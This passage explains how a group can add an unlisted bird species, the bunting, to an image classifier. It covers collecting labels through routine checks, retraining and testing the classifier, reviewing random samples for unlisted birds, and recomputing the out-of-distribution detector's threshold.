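These checks also produce labels, so after five weeks the group has about 275 labeled photographs of buntings and can train a copy of the classifier with the bunting as its 101st species. This may well work, because a classifier trained with a class for fur seals named most of them correctly, even though a detector almost always missed them. If the copy separates buntings from sparrows in photographs of birds that weren't in its training data, the group can adopt it and stop the routine checks. If it still confuses them, the images may be too small to show the bill, and the group can try larger ones next. Where even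 an expert can't tell from the photograph, the right label is "sparrow or bunting".

Collecting labels makes sense for a species that keeps turning up and that somebody can name. A rare visitor may never be photographed often enough, so a person will still need to review its photographs. The group can't write a review rule for a species it hasn't thought of, so the person should also check a random sample of accepted photographs. If a sample of 200 contains no unlisted birds, they probably appear in less than 1.5% of all accepted photographs.

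After the group chooses a score and a set of classes, it runs the final test on the twenty species it kept back. If the group adds the bunting, it has to recompute the class means, covariance and threshold, then test the 29 remaining unlisted species on the new classifier. One of them may resemble the bunting more than it resembles any of the original 100 species, so the detector may now accept a species it used to reject.
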